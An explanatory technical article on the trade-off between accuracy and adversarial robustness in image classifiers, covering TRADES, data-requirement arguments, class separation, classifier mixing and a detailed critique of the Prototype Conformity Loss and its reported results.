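There is some evidence that real images contain similar features. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. When they removed enough of the least correlated pixels, ordinary training on the rest produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did.

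*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that, among 18 ordinary ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. According to its fitted formula, the l∞ change needed to fool a network is about two thirds smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%. The paper suggests that telling dog breeds apart, for example, requires sensitivity to small details, which an attacker can exploit. This fits the argument of Tsipras and colleagues, but the networks also differed in architecture, so the result does not prove that accuracy itself caused the weakness.

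### TRADES, a loss with an adjustable balance

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a training loss that lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. They start by splitting the robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean images the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted change to push them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

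L(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε} KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, and L is the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a correct answer on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The KL term penalises the network if a permitted change to the image alters its answer, so it pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms.

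PGD training compares the network's prediction on the attacked image x′ with the correct label, while TRADES compares it with the network's prediction on the clean image x, even if that prediction is wrong. TRADES finds x′ by taking PGD steps that increase the KL divergence between the two predictions. These steps have to start from a slightly noisy copy of x, because the divergence is at its minimum at x and its gradient there is zero.

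A large β rewards predictions that change little under attack, even when they are less confident, and some of the less confident ones will be wrong. Suppose network A gives a picture of a cat a probability of 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", while network B gives it 70% and 30%. An attack changes both predictions to 60% and 40%. The clean loss is 0.105 for A and 0.357 for B, and the divergence is 0.226 for A and 0.022 for B. The total loss is the clean loss plus β times the divergence. With β = 1 it is 0.33 for A and 0.38 for B, so training favours A. With β = 6 it is 1.46 for A and 0.49 for B, so training favours B.

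Zhang and colleagues varied β for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each point of clean accuracy lost brings less robustness, falling from about 4.2 points for β between 0.1 and 1 to about 1.1 for β between 1 and 5. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and increased robustness from 91.09% to 95.65%.

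On a wider CIFAR-10 network, β = 1 gave 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, and β = 6 gave 84.92% and 56.61%. Raising β therefore added 3.7 points of natural error and removed 11.2 points of boundary error. The PGD-trained network that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison had 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust accuracy, so TRADES with β = 1 was better on both measures. Rice and colleagues later showed that part of this apparent advantage came from stopping training early, but β can be used to balance clean and robust accuracy with or without early stopping.

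### Are there too few training images?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, argue instead that robust classification is difficult because a dataset large enough for ordinary accuracy may be far too small for robustness.

Their main example has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is yθ plus random noise, where θ is a list of d unknown numbers, each typically about 1 in size. They set the noise so that a single training example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. Learning a classifier that is robust to perturbations within a budget ε takes on the order of ε²√d examples, and they prove that no training method can do it with fewer than about ε²√d / log d. Ignoring constants, the number of examples needed for a fixed ε therefore grows roughly with √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-sized input.

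The proof relies on the attacker being able to cancel the learner's estimate of θ. With few examples and a lot of noise, the best estimate is close to zero in every coordinate. If every coordinate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from an input of class +1, or add it to an input of class −1. The two classes then can't be distinguished using only those training examples, so any classifier learned from them is wrong half the time. With more examples, the estimate becomes too large to cancel. Unlike in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, enough data gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

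The amount of data needed depends on the kind of input. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs made only of +1s and −1s. Rounding each altered value back to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST is close to this case. Adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images a network needed on MNIST, but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

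Their experiments on real images show that robust accuracy needs more training data than clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a PGD-trained network classified almost all attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data, and concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

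Some of the extra images need no labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into one part for accuracy and one for whether the answer stays the same under attack. Measuring the second part requires no labels, so training can reduce it with unlabelled images. They prove that with enough unlabelled images, robust learning in the setting of Schmidt and colleagues becomes almost as easy as ordinary learning, and they report gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) applies the idea to TRADES. An ordinary network first labels the extra images, and the robust network then learns to reproduce those labels on clean and attacked versions. Later researchers used extra real or generated images to raise clean and robust accuracy together.

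A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy better than it explains low clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that when training images were scarce, adversarial training could improve clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, because the altered images acted as extra data. As they added images, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. If a shortage of data were the only cause of that loss, the gap between ordinary and adversarially trained networks should have closed as the training set grew.

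Theoretical work also shows that collecting more data is not guaranteed to remove the loss, though none of the proofs is about photographs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more data can improve the clean accuracy of robust models, reduce it, or make it fall and then recover. It cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that in all but the simplest case it considers, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

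### Are the classes far enough apart?

The conflict is easiest to see when classes lie very close together. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1 and the correct label alternates between two classes every ε. The perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always push an input into a neighbouring interval with the other label. Giving every input the same label lowers the robust error to 50% but raises the natural error to 50%.

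Yang and colleagues checked whether real images are this close together. For every training image, they found the nearest image of another class under the l∞ norm. The smallest such distances were:

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

On CIFAR-10, any two training images of different classes differ by at least 54 steps out of 255 in at least one colour value, while the attacker may change each value by only 8. Test images also differ by at least 54 steps from training images of other classes. The measurements for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes) exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

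They then proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that also withstands every change of up to r. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others, so a change of up to r leaves it at most r from its own class and at least r from the others. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an attacked image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

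Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off and that it is not inherent. They reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the classes in the constructed problem overlap, because normal distributions extend without limit, and that the theorem requires a perturbation budget of at least 2η. They argue that real image classes are separated by much more than the perturbation budgets used in practice.

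The proof is sound, but it assumes that the classifier knows every possible image of each class. A program with only the training images can compare a new image with its nearest neighbours among them. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that this method has a clean accuracy of only about 35% on CIFAR-10. A robust and accurate classifier may exist but be impossible to learn from the available images.

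The measured distances are also weaker evidence of separation than they seem, because in high dimensions even overlapping classes produce samples that are far apart. In the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers used above and a budget of 0.6, two examples of opposite classes lie within twice the budget of each other only if all hundred weak features are close at once, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁵. A sample of 50,000 examples would almost certainly look well separated, even though the trade-off provably exists. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that the underlying distributions are separated. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed that perfect robust classifiers might exist for some datasets, but argued that networks could still depend on fragile features for their accuracy.

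The training experiments support part of Yang and colleagues' case. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly and 83.51% of clean test images, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 points for an ordinary network. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the trained network scored about 93% on the training images and 44% on the test images. The network could fit the training set both accurately and robustly, so its size was not the main obstacle to doing the same on new images.

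To reduce that failure, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training. On SVHN with TRADES at β = 3, clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Clean accuracy was still 2.6 points below that of an ordinary network with dropout. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at β = 6, where robust accuracy rose by almost four points but clean accuracy rose by only 0.2 points and stayed nine points below that of the ordinary network.

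These results show that better training can recover some of the lost accuracy. It is unclear how much of the remaining loss comes from poor methods, since a shortage of data would also produce large gaps between training and test accuracy. A summary in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still links the trade-off to features that help ordinary classification but change easily under attack.

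### Mixing an ordinary and a robust classifier

Bai and colleagues avoid asking one network to do both jobs. They train or download an ordinary network and a robust one, run both on each image, and mix their probabilities:

mᵢ(x) = (1 − α) · sᵢ(x) + α · rᵢ(x)

Here sᵢ is the ordinary network's probability for class i, rᵢ is the robust network's, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The mixture outputs the logarithm of mᵢ because most attacks are designed for logits. If it output probabilities, these attacks would in effect apply softmax twice, which could cause gradient masking.

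The method works because a robust network is usually more confident when it is right, even under attack, than when it is wrong on a clean image. For example, suppose the robust network's weight is α = 0.8 and an attack on a picture of a cat makes the ordinary network give "dog" 100%, while the robust network gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 30%. The mixture gives "cat" 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% and "dog" 20% + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%, so it is still correct. On another cat picture, without an attack, the robust network may wrongly favour "dog", giving it 50% and "cat" 40%, while the ordinary network gives "cat" 99%. The mixture then gives "cat" about 52% and "dog" 40%.

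Bai and colleagues prove that the ordinary network cannot overturn the robust network's answer if α is at least ½ and the robust network's lead over every other class is at least (1 − α)/α throughout the permitted range. With α = 0.8, the required lead is 25 percentage points. The guarantee depends on mixing probabilities rather than logits, because a fooled network's logits can be any size but its probabilities cannot exceed 1.

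Choosing α separately for each image improves the results further. Bai and colleagues prove that, with some rule for choosing α, the combined classifier would match the ordinary network's clean accuracy and the robust network's robust accuracy. The rule in their proof picks whichever network is right, which requires knowing the image's correct label, so they instead train a small mixing network, adapted from a detector of adversarial examples, to estimate a suitable α.

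An attacker could also exploit the mixing network, since a change to the image might lower α and give the ordinary network more weight. Bai and colleagues therefore tested attacks that use the gradients of the whole system, including the mixing network, and trained the mixing network against an adapted version of AutoAttack. Earlier detectors had worked against the attacks used in their training but not always against others, so this protection is less certain than the guarantee for a fixed α. Setting a minimum value for α would restore a guarantee but reduce clean accuracy.

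*MixedNUTS* (2024) removes the mixing network. It instead adjusts the robust network's logits with a formula that increases the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. The formula has three parameters, which a search chooses along with α, so neither network needs further training. At 8/255 the results were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
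|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 95.23% | 68.06% | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| *MixedNUTS* | 95.19% | 69.71% | 83.08% | 41.80% |

When Bai and colleagues submitted their CIFAR-100 model to RobustBench, it was the second most robust on the list, and its clean accuracy was ten points above every other model's. Much of that accuracy comes from ordinary networks pre-trained on large datasets, so comparing it with a single network trained only on CIFAR images would be misleading. Each picture also passes through two large networks. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Bunzel uses as a reference still scores 99.44% on clean images, about four points more than either mixture.

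### Training methods in 2026

Other researchers still try to improve the balance within training. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws the budget at random during training, with an adjustable chance of drawing zero, which leaves the image clean. A wide CIFAR-10 network trained this way scored 94.19% on clean images, 82.62% at 2/255, 69.40% at 4/255 and 48.27% at 8/255. Doubling the weight on clean images raised clean accuracy to 94.56% but lowered accuracy at 8/255 to 46.63%. On the smaller ResNet-18, the same change raised clean accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77% and accuracy at 8/255 from 43.45% to 44.85%, so the original weighting was not optimal for that network.

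*Robust Alignment* (2026) proposes a modified form of PGD training. The paper ranks methods by the mean of clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy, and reports a higher mean than nine recent methods for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. This mean weights clean accuracy and robustness equally, so very different classifiers can have the same score. In Zhang and colleagues' results for TRADES, the mean stays between 65.8% and 66.8% as β rises from 1 to 5, while clean accuracy falls by more than five points.

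## How the Prototype Conformity Loss works, 2019

Adversarial training changes the images that a network learns from, whereas the Prototype Conformity Loss (PCL) adds a requirement about the network's features.

### The diagnosis

The last layer of a classifier uses only an image's features, so an attacker has to move those features across the boundary between two classes to change the prediction. Mustafa and colleagues argue that this is easy because the features of different classes lie close together.

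"Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks" attributes much of the networks' vulnerability to the cross-entropy loss, which sets no minimum distance between classes. The loss also has less effect as the network becomes confident. Its gradient with respect to the correct class's logit is p_y − 1, which has a magnitude of 0.5 when the correct class has a probability of 50%, but only 0.01 when it has 99%. A training image can reach 99% and still be close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to change its predicted class.

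To make the argument precise, they consider all the features that an attacker can produce from one image x within the budget:

P_ε(x) = { F(x + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The network turns an image x into a list of features F(x). The image's adversarial polytope is the set of all lists F(x + δ) that an attacker can produce with an allowed change δ to the pixels. If the polytope for a picture of a cat overlaps the polytope for a picture of a dog, some list of features can come from either picture. The last layer gives that list a single label, so an attacker can fool the network on at least one of the two pictures. PCL is meant to prevent such overlaps.

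Whether two sets overlap depends on how far an attack can move the features and on the gap between the classes, which PCL widens.

### The loss, term by term

Each class gets a prototype, a point in feature space that stands for the class. The prototypes are ordinary trainable numbers, which the training program adjusts along with the network's weights. For an image with features f and correct class y, out of k classes, the loss is

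L_PC = ‖f − c_y‖ − 1/(k − 1) · Σ_{j≠y} ( ‖f − c_j‖ + ‖c_y − c_j‖ )

where c_y is the prototype of the correct class, each c_j is the prototype of another class, and ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean distance. The term ‖f − c_y‖ grows as the image's features move away from their own prototype, so reducing it draws the class together. The terms inside the sum have a minus sign, so the loss falls as they grow. They push the features away from the other prototypes and push the prototypes away from each other. Dividing by k − 1 turns the sum into an average over the other classes.

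For example, take two classes with prototypes at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and an image of the first class with features (1, 0). The features are 1 unit from their own prototype and 3 from the other, and the prototypes are 4 apart, so the loss is 1 − (3 + 4) = −6. Moving the features to (0, 0) lowers it to 0 − (4 + 4) = −8. Moving the second prototype to (5, 0) instead also lowers it to 1 − (4 + 5) = −8.

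The loss averages distances over the other classes, so it can stay the same even when one wrong prototype is much closer. Suppose there are ten classes and an image's features sit exactly on their own prototype. If all nine other prototypes are 9 units away, the loss is −18. If one is 1 unit away and eight are 10 units away, the average distance is still 9 and the loss is still −18. If the classifier picks the nearest prototype, an attacker must move the features at least 4.5 units in the first arrangement but only 0.5 in the second. The formula gives no extra weight to pairs of classes that are easy to confuse, such as cats and dogs.

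In 2020 Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, in *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, a longer journal version of the paper, printed the same loss with every distance squared. This looks like a detail, but it changes what the loss does. The gradient of the squared version with respect to the features is

2(f − c_y) − 2/(k − 1) · Σ_{j≠y} (f − c_j) = 2(c̄ − c_y)

where c̄ is the mean of the other classes' prototypes. The features f cancel out. Every image of a class therefore gets the same push, away from the mean of the other prototypes, wherever its features happen to be. The push doesn't gather the features around their prototype, and it doesn't stop when they reach it. In the two-class example, the squared loss is 1 − (9 + 16) = −24. If the features move to (−5, 0), five times as far from their own prototype as before, the squared loss falls to 25 − (81 + 16) = −72.

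The 2019 formula behaves better here. With several classes, it is lowest at the image's own prototype, as long as the other prototypes don't all lie in the same direction from it. With only two classes, the loss is flat behind the prototype, so (0, 0) and (−5, 0) both give −8. The squared version also gives a lower loss to the more dangerous of the two ten-class arrangements (−178) than to the safer one (−162).

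It is unclear which formula produced the published results. Nearly all the accuracies that the two papers report for the main PCL models match to the last decimal, so the papers presumably describe the same trained networks. If so, one of the formulas was not the one used in training.

### The debt to center loss

PCL builds on center loss, which Wen, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, introduced in 2016. Face recognition needs features that are nearly the same for all photographs of one person. Center loss encourages this with a single term for each image:

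L_C = ½ ‖f − c_y‖²

After each batch, the training program moves each centre c_y part of the way towards the average features of that class's images in the batch. This term does not keep different classes apart, so a network could reduce it to zero by giving every image the same features and placing every centre at that point. Cross-entropy prevents this collapse, because the network could not classify images that all had the same features.

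Mustafa and colleagues kept the pull towards the centre and added the two terms that push classes apart. They also made the centres trainable, so the gradient of the loss moves them directly, and applied the loss at several depths of the network. The added terms replace the risk of collapse with the risk that the loss decreases without limit, because the centres can always move further apart. Center loss, by contrast, can never fall below zero.

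Two older losses also separate classes by distance. A contrastive loss takes pairs of images and pulls them together if they share a class, and otherwise pushes them apart until they reach a set margin. A triplet loss takes three images and requires the first to be closer, by a set margin, to one of its own class than to one of another class. PCL compares each image with k prototypes instead of with other images, so it doesn't need to form pairs or triplets. Mustafa and colleagues timed an epoch on CIFAR-10 at 102.9 seconds with PCL, 102.0 with center loss, 133.5 with contrastive loss, 138.1 with triplet loss and 25.9 with ordinary cross-entropy. Over the number of epochs they used for each loss, training took about 8.6 hours with PCL, 15.3 hours with triplet loss and 71 minutes with cross-entropy.

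### Where the loss acts, and the training schedule

For the CIFAR sets and SVHN, Mustafa and colleagues used a ResNet-110, a residual network with about 110 layers. It has an opening convolution, three stages of twelve blocks each, and then a layer of 1,024 units that feeds the class scores. They applied PCL at three points:

| Point in the network | Route to the loss | Length of each prototype |
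|---|---|---|
| After the second stage | Averaging, then an extra layer | 512 |
| After the third stage | Averaging | 256 |
| Before the class scores | The 1,024-unit layer itself | 1,024 |

"Averaging" means replacing each filter's outputs with their mean over the whole image, which leaves one number per filter. Each class has a separate prototype at each of the three points. For CIFAR-10, that makes 30 prototypes containing 17,920 numbers in total.

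The extra layer after the second stage belongs to an auxiliary branch, a side path that leads only to the loss. Adding losses partway through a network is called deep supervision. Mustafa and colleagues wanted classes to be separate well before the last layer, so that a change to the pixels would be less likely to build up into a change of class. They did not apply the loss to the first layers because those layers cannot yet separate the classes, and forcing them to do so made the network worse at classifying clean images.

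The descriptions of the total loss differ slightly. The formula for the branches gives each branch both a cross-entropy term and a PCL term, but the pseudocode and the architecture table use cross-entropy only at the end of the network and PCL alone at the branches. The pseudocode in the journal version also multiplies the PCL terms by a weight τ, which the 2019 version does not have.

Training has two phases. The network first trains with cross-entropy alone, for 200 epochs on the CIFAR sets and SVHN and for 50 on MNIST. It then trains for 300 epochs with the joint loss, in batches of 256 images. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold at epochs 200 and 250. Mustafa and colleagues explain in the notes to their released code that the first phase helps clusters form faster. By the time PCL begins, images of one class already have roughly similar features, so the prototypes can settle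 on the clusters that have begun to form.

A trained network could classify a new image by finding the nearest prototype:

predicted class = argmin_j ‖f − c_j‖

Mustafa and colleagues also describe a stricter rule in which each class has its own ball in feature space and an image outside every ball counts as adversarial. But the loss contains no radius for these balls, and the formula above always returns a class, however far away the nearest prototype is. In their experiments, they used the network's usual last layer and softmax for predictions instead of either rule, and found that this performed as well as choosing the nearest prototype. The prototypes therefore affect the network only during training, and the developer can delete them and the auxiliary branch afterwards without changing any prediction.

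### Why a larger scale lowers the loss

Multiplying every coordinate in the two-class example by 10 puts the prototypes at (0, 0) and (40, 0) and the features at (10, 0). The loss falls from −6 to 10 − (30 + 40) = −60. The features are still three times as far from the wrong prototype as from the right one, and the nearest-prototype rule gives the same answer for every image.

A network can multiply its features by 10 and divide the weights of its last layer by 10 without changing any logit. This improves PCL by 54 but leaves the softmax probabilities, the cross-entropy loss and the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels unchanged, so every attack that worked before still works.

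The loss therefore falls as features grow and prototypes move apart, even when this brings no robustness. The formula implies this but does not show how much of the training went into such growth. With plain distances, the loss in the example is −6s at scale s, so each further unit of scale lowers it by 6. With squared distances, the loss is −24s², so each further unit lowers it by more than the last, and it reaches −2,400 at ten times the original scale.

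The limited number of epochs and the lower learning rate towards the end of training may hold the growth back. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would oppose it directly, but Mustafa and colleagues do not list it among their settings. A developer could also divide each feature vector and each prototype by its length before computing the loss, so that their scale would not affect it.

For a figure in the journal version, Mustafa and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with just two features, so that they could plot them, and drew the ten classes every 25 epochs. The prototypes moved steadily apart, which the caption describes as "resulting in a guaranteed robustness against adversarial attacks". But the prototypes would also move apart if the network only enlarged its features. To tell whether the network had become more robust, one would have to compare how far an attack moves the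 features with the distance between the classes.

### When a wide margin protects an image

The claim of guaranteed robustness comes from two propositions in the 2019 paper. In the first, Mustafa and colleagues state that reducing the overlap between the adversarial polytopes of different classes makes attacks less successful. They define the overlap as a volume.

This is partly right, since an attacker can fool the network on at least one of two images from different classes if the features reachable from each overlap. But the attacker needs only one point, so shrinking the overlap to a tenth of its volume may leave the same images open to attack. Removing the overlap entirely isn't enough either, because the last layer may put the boundary between classes in the wrong place. Suppose that features are single numbers, that an attacker can move a cat's feature anywhere from 0 to 3 and a dog's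 anywhere from 4 to 7, and that the boundary is at 2. The ranges don't overlap, but the attacker can still make the network classify the cat as a dog by moving its feature above 2. The absence of overlap shows that a robust last layer could exist for those images, but not that training has found it.

Let λ be the greatest distance from the centre of an image's polytope to its outer edge. According to the second proposition, the classifier is guaranteed to be robust within the budget ε if the closest two images of different classes are more than 2λ apart in feature space.

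The reasoning resembles Yang and colleagues' proof about classes that are well separated in pixel space. If no attack can move a feature by more than λ, and two features start more than 2λ apart, no attack can push either one across a boundary halfway between them.

The statement needs a small correction because an image's features need not be at the centre of its polytope. For example, suppose an attacker can move a cat image's feature from 0 to anywhere between 0 and 2, and a dog image's feature from 3 to anywhere between 1 and 3. Both ranges have a radius of 1, and the original features are 3 apart, which is more than 2λ, yet the ranges overlap between 1 and 2. The argument works if λ is instead the greatest distance an attack can move an image's features from their starting point. That distance is 2 in this example, so the original features would have to be more than 4 apart.

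The more serious problem is that PCL rewards a wider margin but does not limit λ, and an image's protection depends on the ratio of the margin to λ. The threat model limits how far an attacker can move an image in pixel space, but how far the features then move depends on the network, and the training that widens the gap between classes can also increase that distance. Suppose that in the original two-class example an attack can move the features by 1.5, from (1, 0) to (2.5, 0). The boundary between the prototypes is at 2, so the attack succeeds. Multiplying the features and prototypes by 10 widens the gap between the prototypes from 4 to 40 and moves the boundary to 20. But the same change to the pixels now moves the features by 15, from 10 to 25, so the attack still succeeds.

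The condition also has to hold for every image the classifier is given. Training can push the features of training images apart, but the features of test images may lie closer to a boundary and move further under attack. Nobody can compute λ or robust accuracy exactly for a network of this size. Attacks give only a lower bound on λ, because a stronger attack might move the features further.

Parseval networks, which Mustafa and colleagues list among earlier defences, try to limit how far features can move by restricting how much each layer can stretch a change in its input. The restriction has to be tight in a deep network because the stretching can compound. If each of 110 layers lengthened a change by 10%, the change would grow by a factor of about 36,000.

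PCL could still help if training widens the margin faster than it increases λ, which may happen for some networks. But the propositions give no reason to expect this, so the case for the method depends on testing it against attacks.

### Mixing in adversarial examples

Adversarial training adds some of the missing constraint on λ. When the training batch includes an attacked picture of a cat, the joint loss penalizes the distance between its features and the cat prototype, just as it does for the clean picture. If both end up near that prototype, the attack has moved the features only a short way relative to the distance to other classes. This works only for attacks like those in training, and a stronger attack may still move the features much further.

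Mustafa and colleagues trained versions of the network on a mixture of clean images and images attacked with either FGSM or PGD. For the CIFAR sets and SVHN, they drew the budget ε at random between 0.01 and 0.05, or about 2.6 to 12.8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Their main tests used a budget of 0.03, the middle of that range, so about half of the training attacks had a smaller budget than the test attack. On MNIST they drew ε between 0.1 and 0.5. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier could resist every permitted change.

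According to the pseudocode, the attack follows the gradient of the joint loss, so it pushes the features away from their own prototype as well as raising the cross-entropy. The algorithm then adds the attacked images to the clean ones. The line for PGD contains only the clipping, which would return the clean image unchanged. This must be a slip, since the equations elsewhere in the paper include the gradient steps.

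Mustafa and colleagues released separate scripts for training with FGSM and with PGD. Their papers describe a PGD attack of ten steps, each of size ε/10 in the 2019 version and ε/4 in the journal version, but do not state whether the attack used in training had the same settings. The step size matters because ten steps of ε/10 add up to exactly ε, so an attack that starts at a random point may not reach the far side of the permitted range. Ten steps of ε/4 can cross the whole range.

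This mixture of clean and attacked images differs from the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues, who used only attacked images and a fixed budget, and is closer to the earlier recipe of Kurakin and colleagues. Tsipras and colleagues found that including clean images in the batch can raise clean accuracy but reduce robustness. A high clean accuracy for PCL with adversarial training may therefore be partly due to the mixture as well as the prototypes. Separating their effects would require training a network on the same mixture and range of budgets, but without the PCL terms.

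## The evidence offered for PCL in 2019

Mustafa and colleagues tested PCL on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). On each dataset they compared an ordinary network, a network trained with PCL, and two networks that combined PCL with adversarial training, one using FGSM and the other PGD.

### Accuracy under white-box attack

The 2019 experiments used three attacks besides FGSM and PGD. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) is PGD without the random start, so its small steps begin at the unaltered image. The Momentum Iterative Method (MIM) adds earlier gradients to the current one to keep the direction steady. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) has no l∞ budget. It searches for a small change that fools the classifier, and a constant c sets the weight given to fooling the classifier relative to keeping the change small.

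These are the results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03 for every attack except C&W, which used c = 0.1:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | BIM | MIM | C&W | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.80% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| PCL | 90.45% | 67.7% | 32.6% | 33.2% | 37.3% | 27.2% |
| PCL + FGSM training | 91.28% | 75.8% | 45.9% | 44.7% | 45.7% | 42.5% |
| PCL + PGD training | 91.89% | 74.9% | 46.0% | 49.3% | 51.8% | 46.7% |

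PCL alone raised accuracy under PGD from almost zero to 27.2% and lowered clean accuracy by about a third of a percentage point. Adding PGD training raised accuracy under PGD to 46.7%. It also raised clean accuracy to about one point above the ordinary network's, whereas the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues had lost 8 to 13 points.

The pattern was similar on the other datasets:

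| Dataset | Budget | Clean, ordinary | Clean, PCL + PGD training | PGD, PCL | PGD, PCL + PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 72.65% | 68.32% | 25.9% | 36.1% |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 93.45% | 94.36% | 33.7% | 47.7% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.71% | 99.28% | 19.9% | 39.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 91.51% | 91.30% | 20.3% | 40.7% |

Mustafa and colleagues state in their abstract that PCL does not reduce accuracy on clean images. This is nearly true of PCL alone, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.75 points. But the most robust CIFAR-100 network lost more than four points, so the usual trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy reappeared on the hardest dataset.

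The 2019 paper describes PGD as the strongest attack and quotes accuracy under PGD as its main result, 46.7% on CIFAR-10 and 36.1% on CIFAR-100. But its tables show that, for the same networks and perturbation budget, BIM reduced accuracy to 46.0% on CIFAR-10 and MIM reduced it to 33.7% on CIFAR-100. Each figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest is the one to quote, and the share of images classified correctly under every attack may have been lower still.

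The increase from 27.2% to 46.7% came from adding adversarial training to PCL. Mustafa and colleagues report no results for a network trained on the same mixture of images without PCL, so the increase does not show how much PCL adds to adversarial training.

### Which parts of the method mattered

To find out where PCL helps, Mustafa and colleagues applied it at different depths of the CIFAR-10 network, without adversarial training:

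| Where PCL acted | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90.80% | 21.40% | 0.01% |
| Opening convolution | 74.30% | 23.71% | 0.01% |
| First stage | 81.92% | 30.96% | 8.04% |
| Second stage | 88.75% | 33.74% | 10.47% |
| Third stage | 90.51% | 39.90% | 11.90% |
| 1,024-unit layer | 91.11% | 47.02% | 13.56% |
| Third stage and 1,024-unit layer | 90.63% | 55.36% | 20.70% |
| Second stage, third stage and 1,024-unit layer | 90.45% | 67.71% | 27.23% |

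Applying PCL at the first convolution lowered clean accuracy by more than 16 points and gave no protection against PGD. PCL was more effective at deeper positions, and applying it at the three deepest together doubled the accuracy of the best single position.

Part of this gain might come from having extra losses inside the network, whatever those losses are. In the journal version, Mustafa and colleagues describe a control network that could test this, with cross-entropy instead of PCL at the same three positions. However, the accuracies they print for cross-entropy match those of the ordinary network with a single loss at the end (90.80% clean and 21.4% under FGSM), so it is unclear whether they measured the control.

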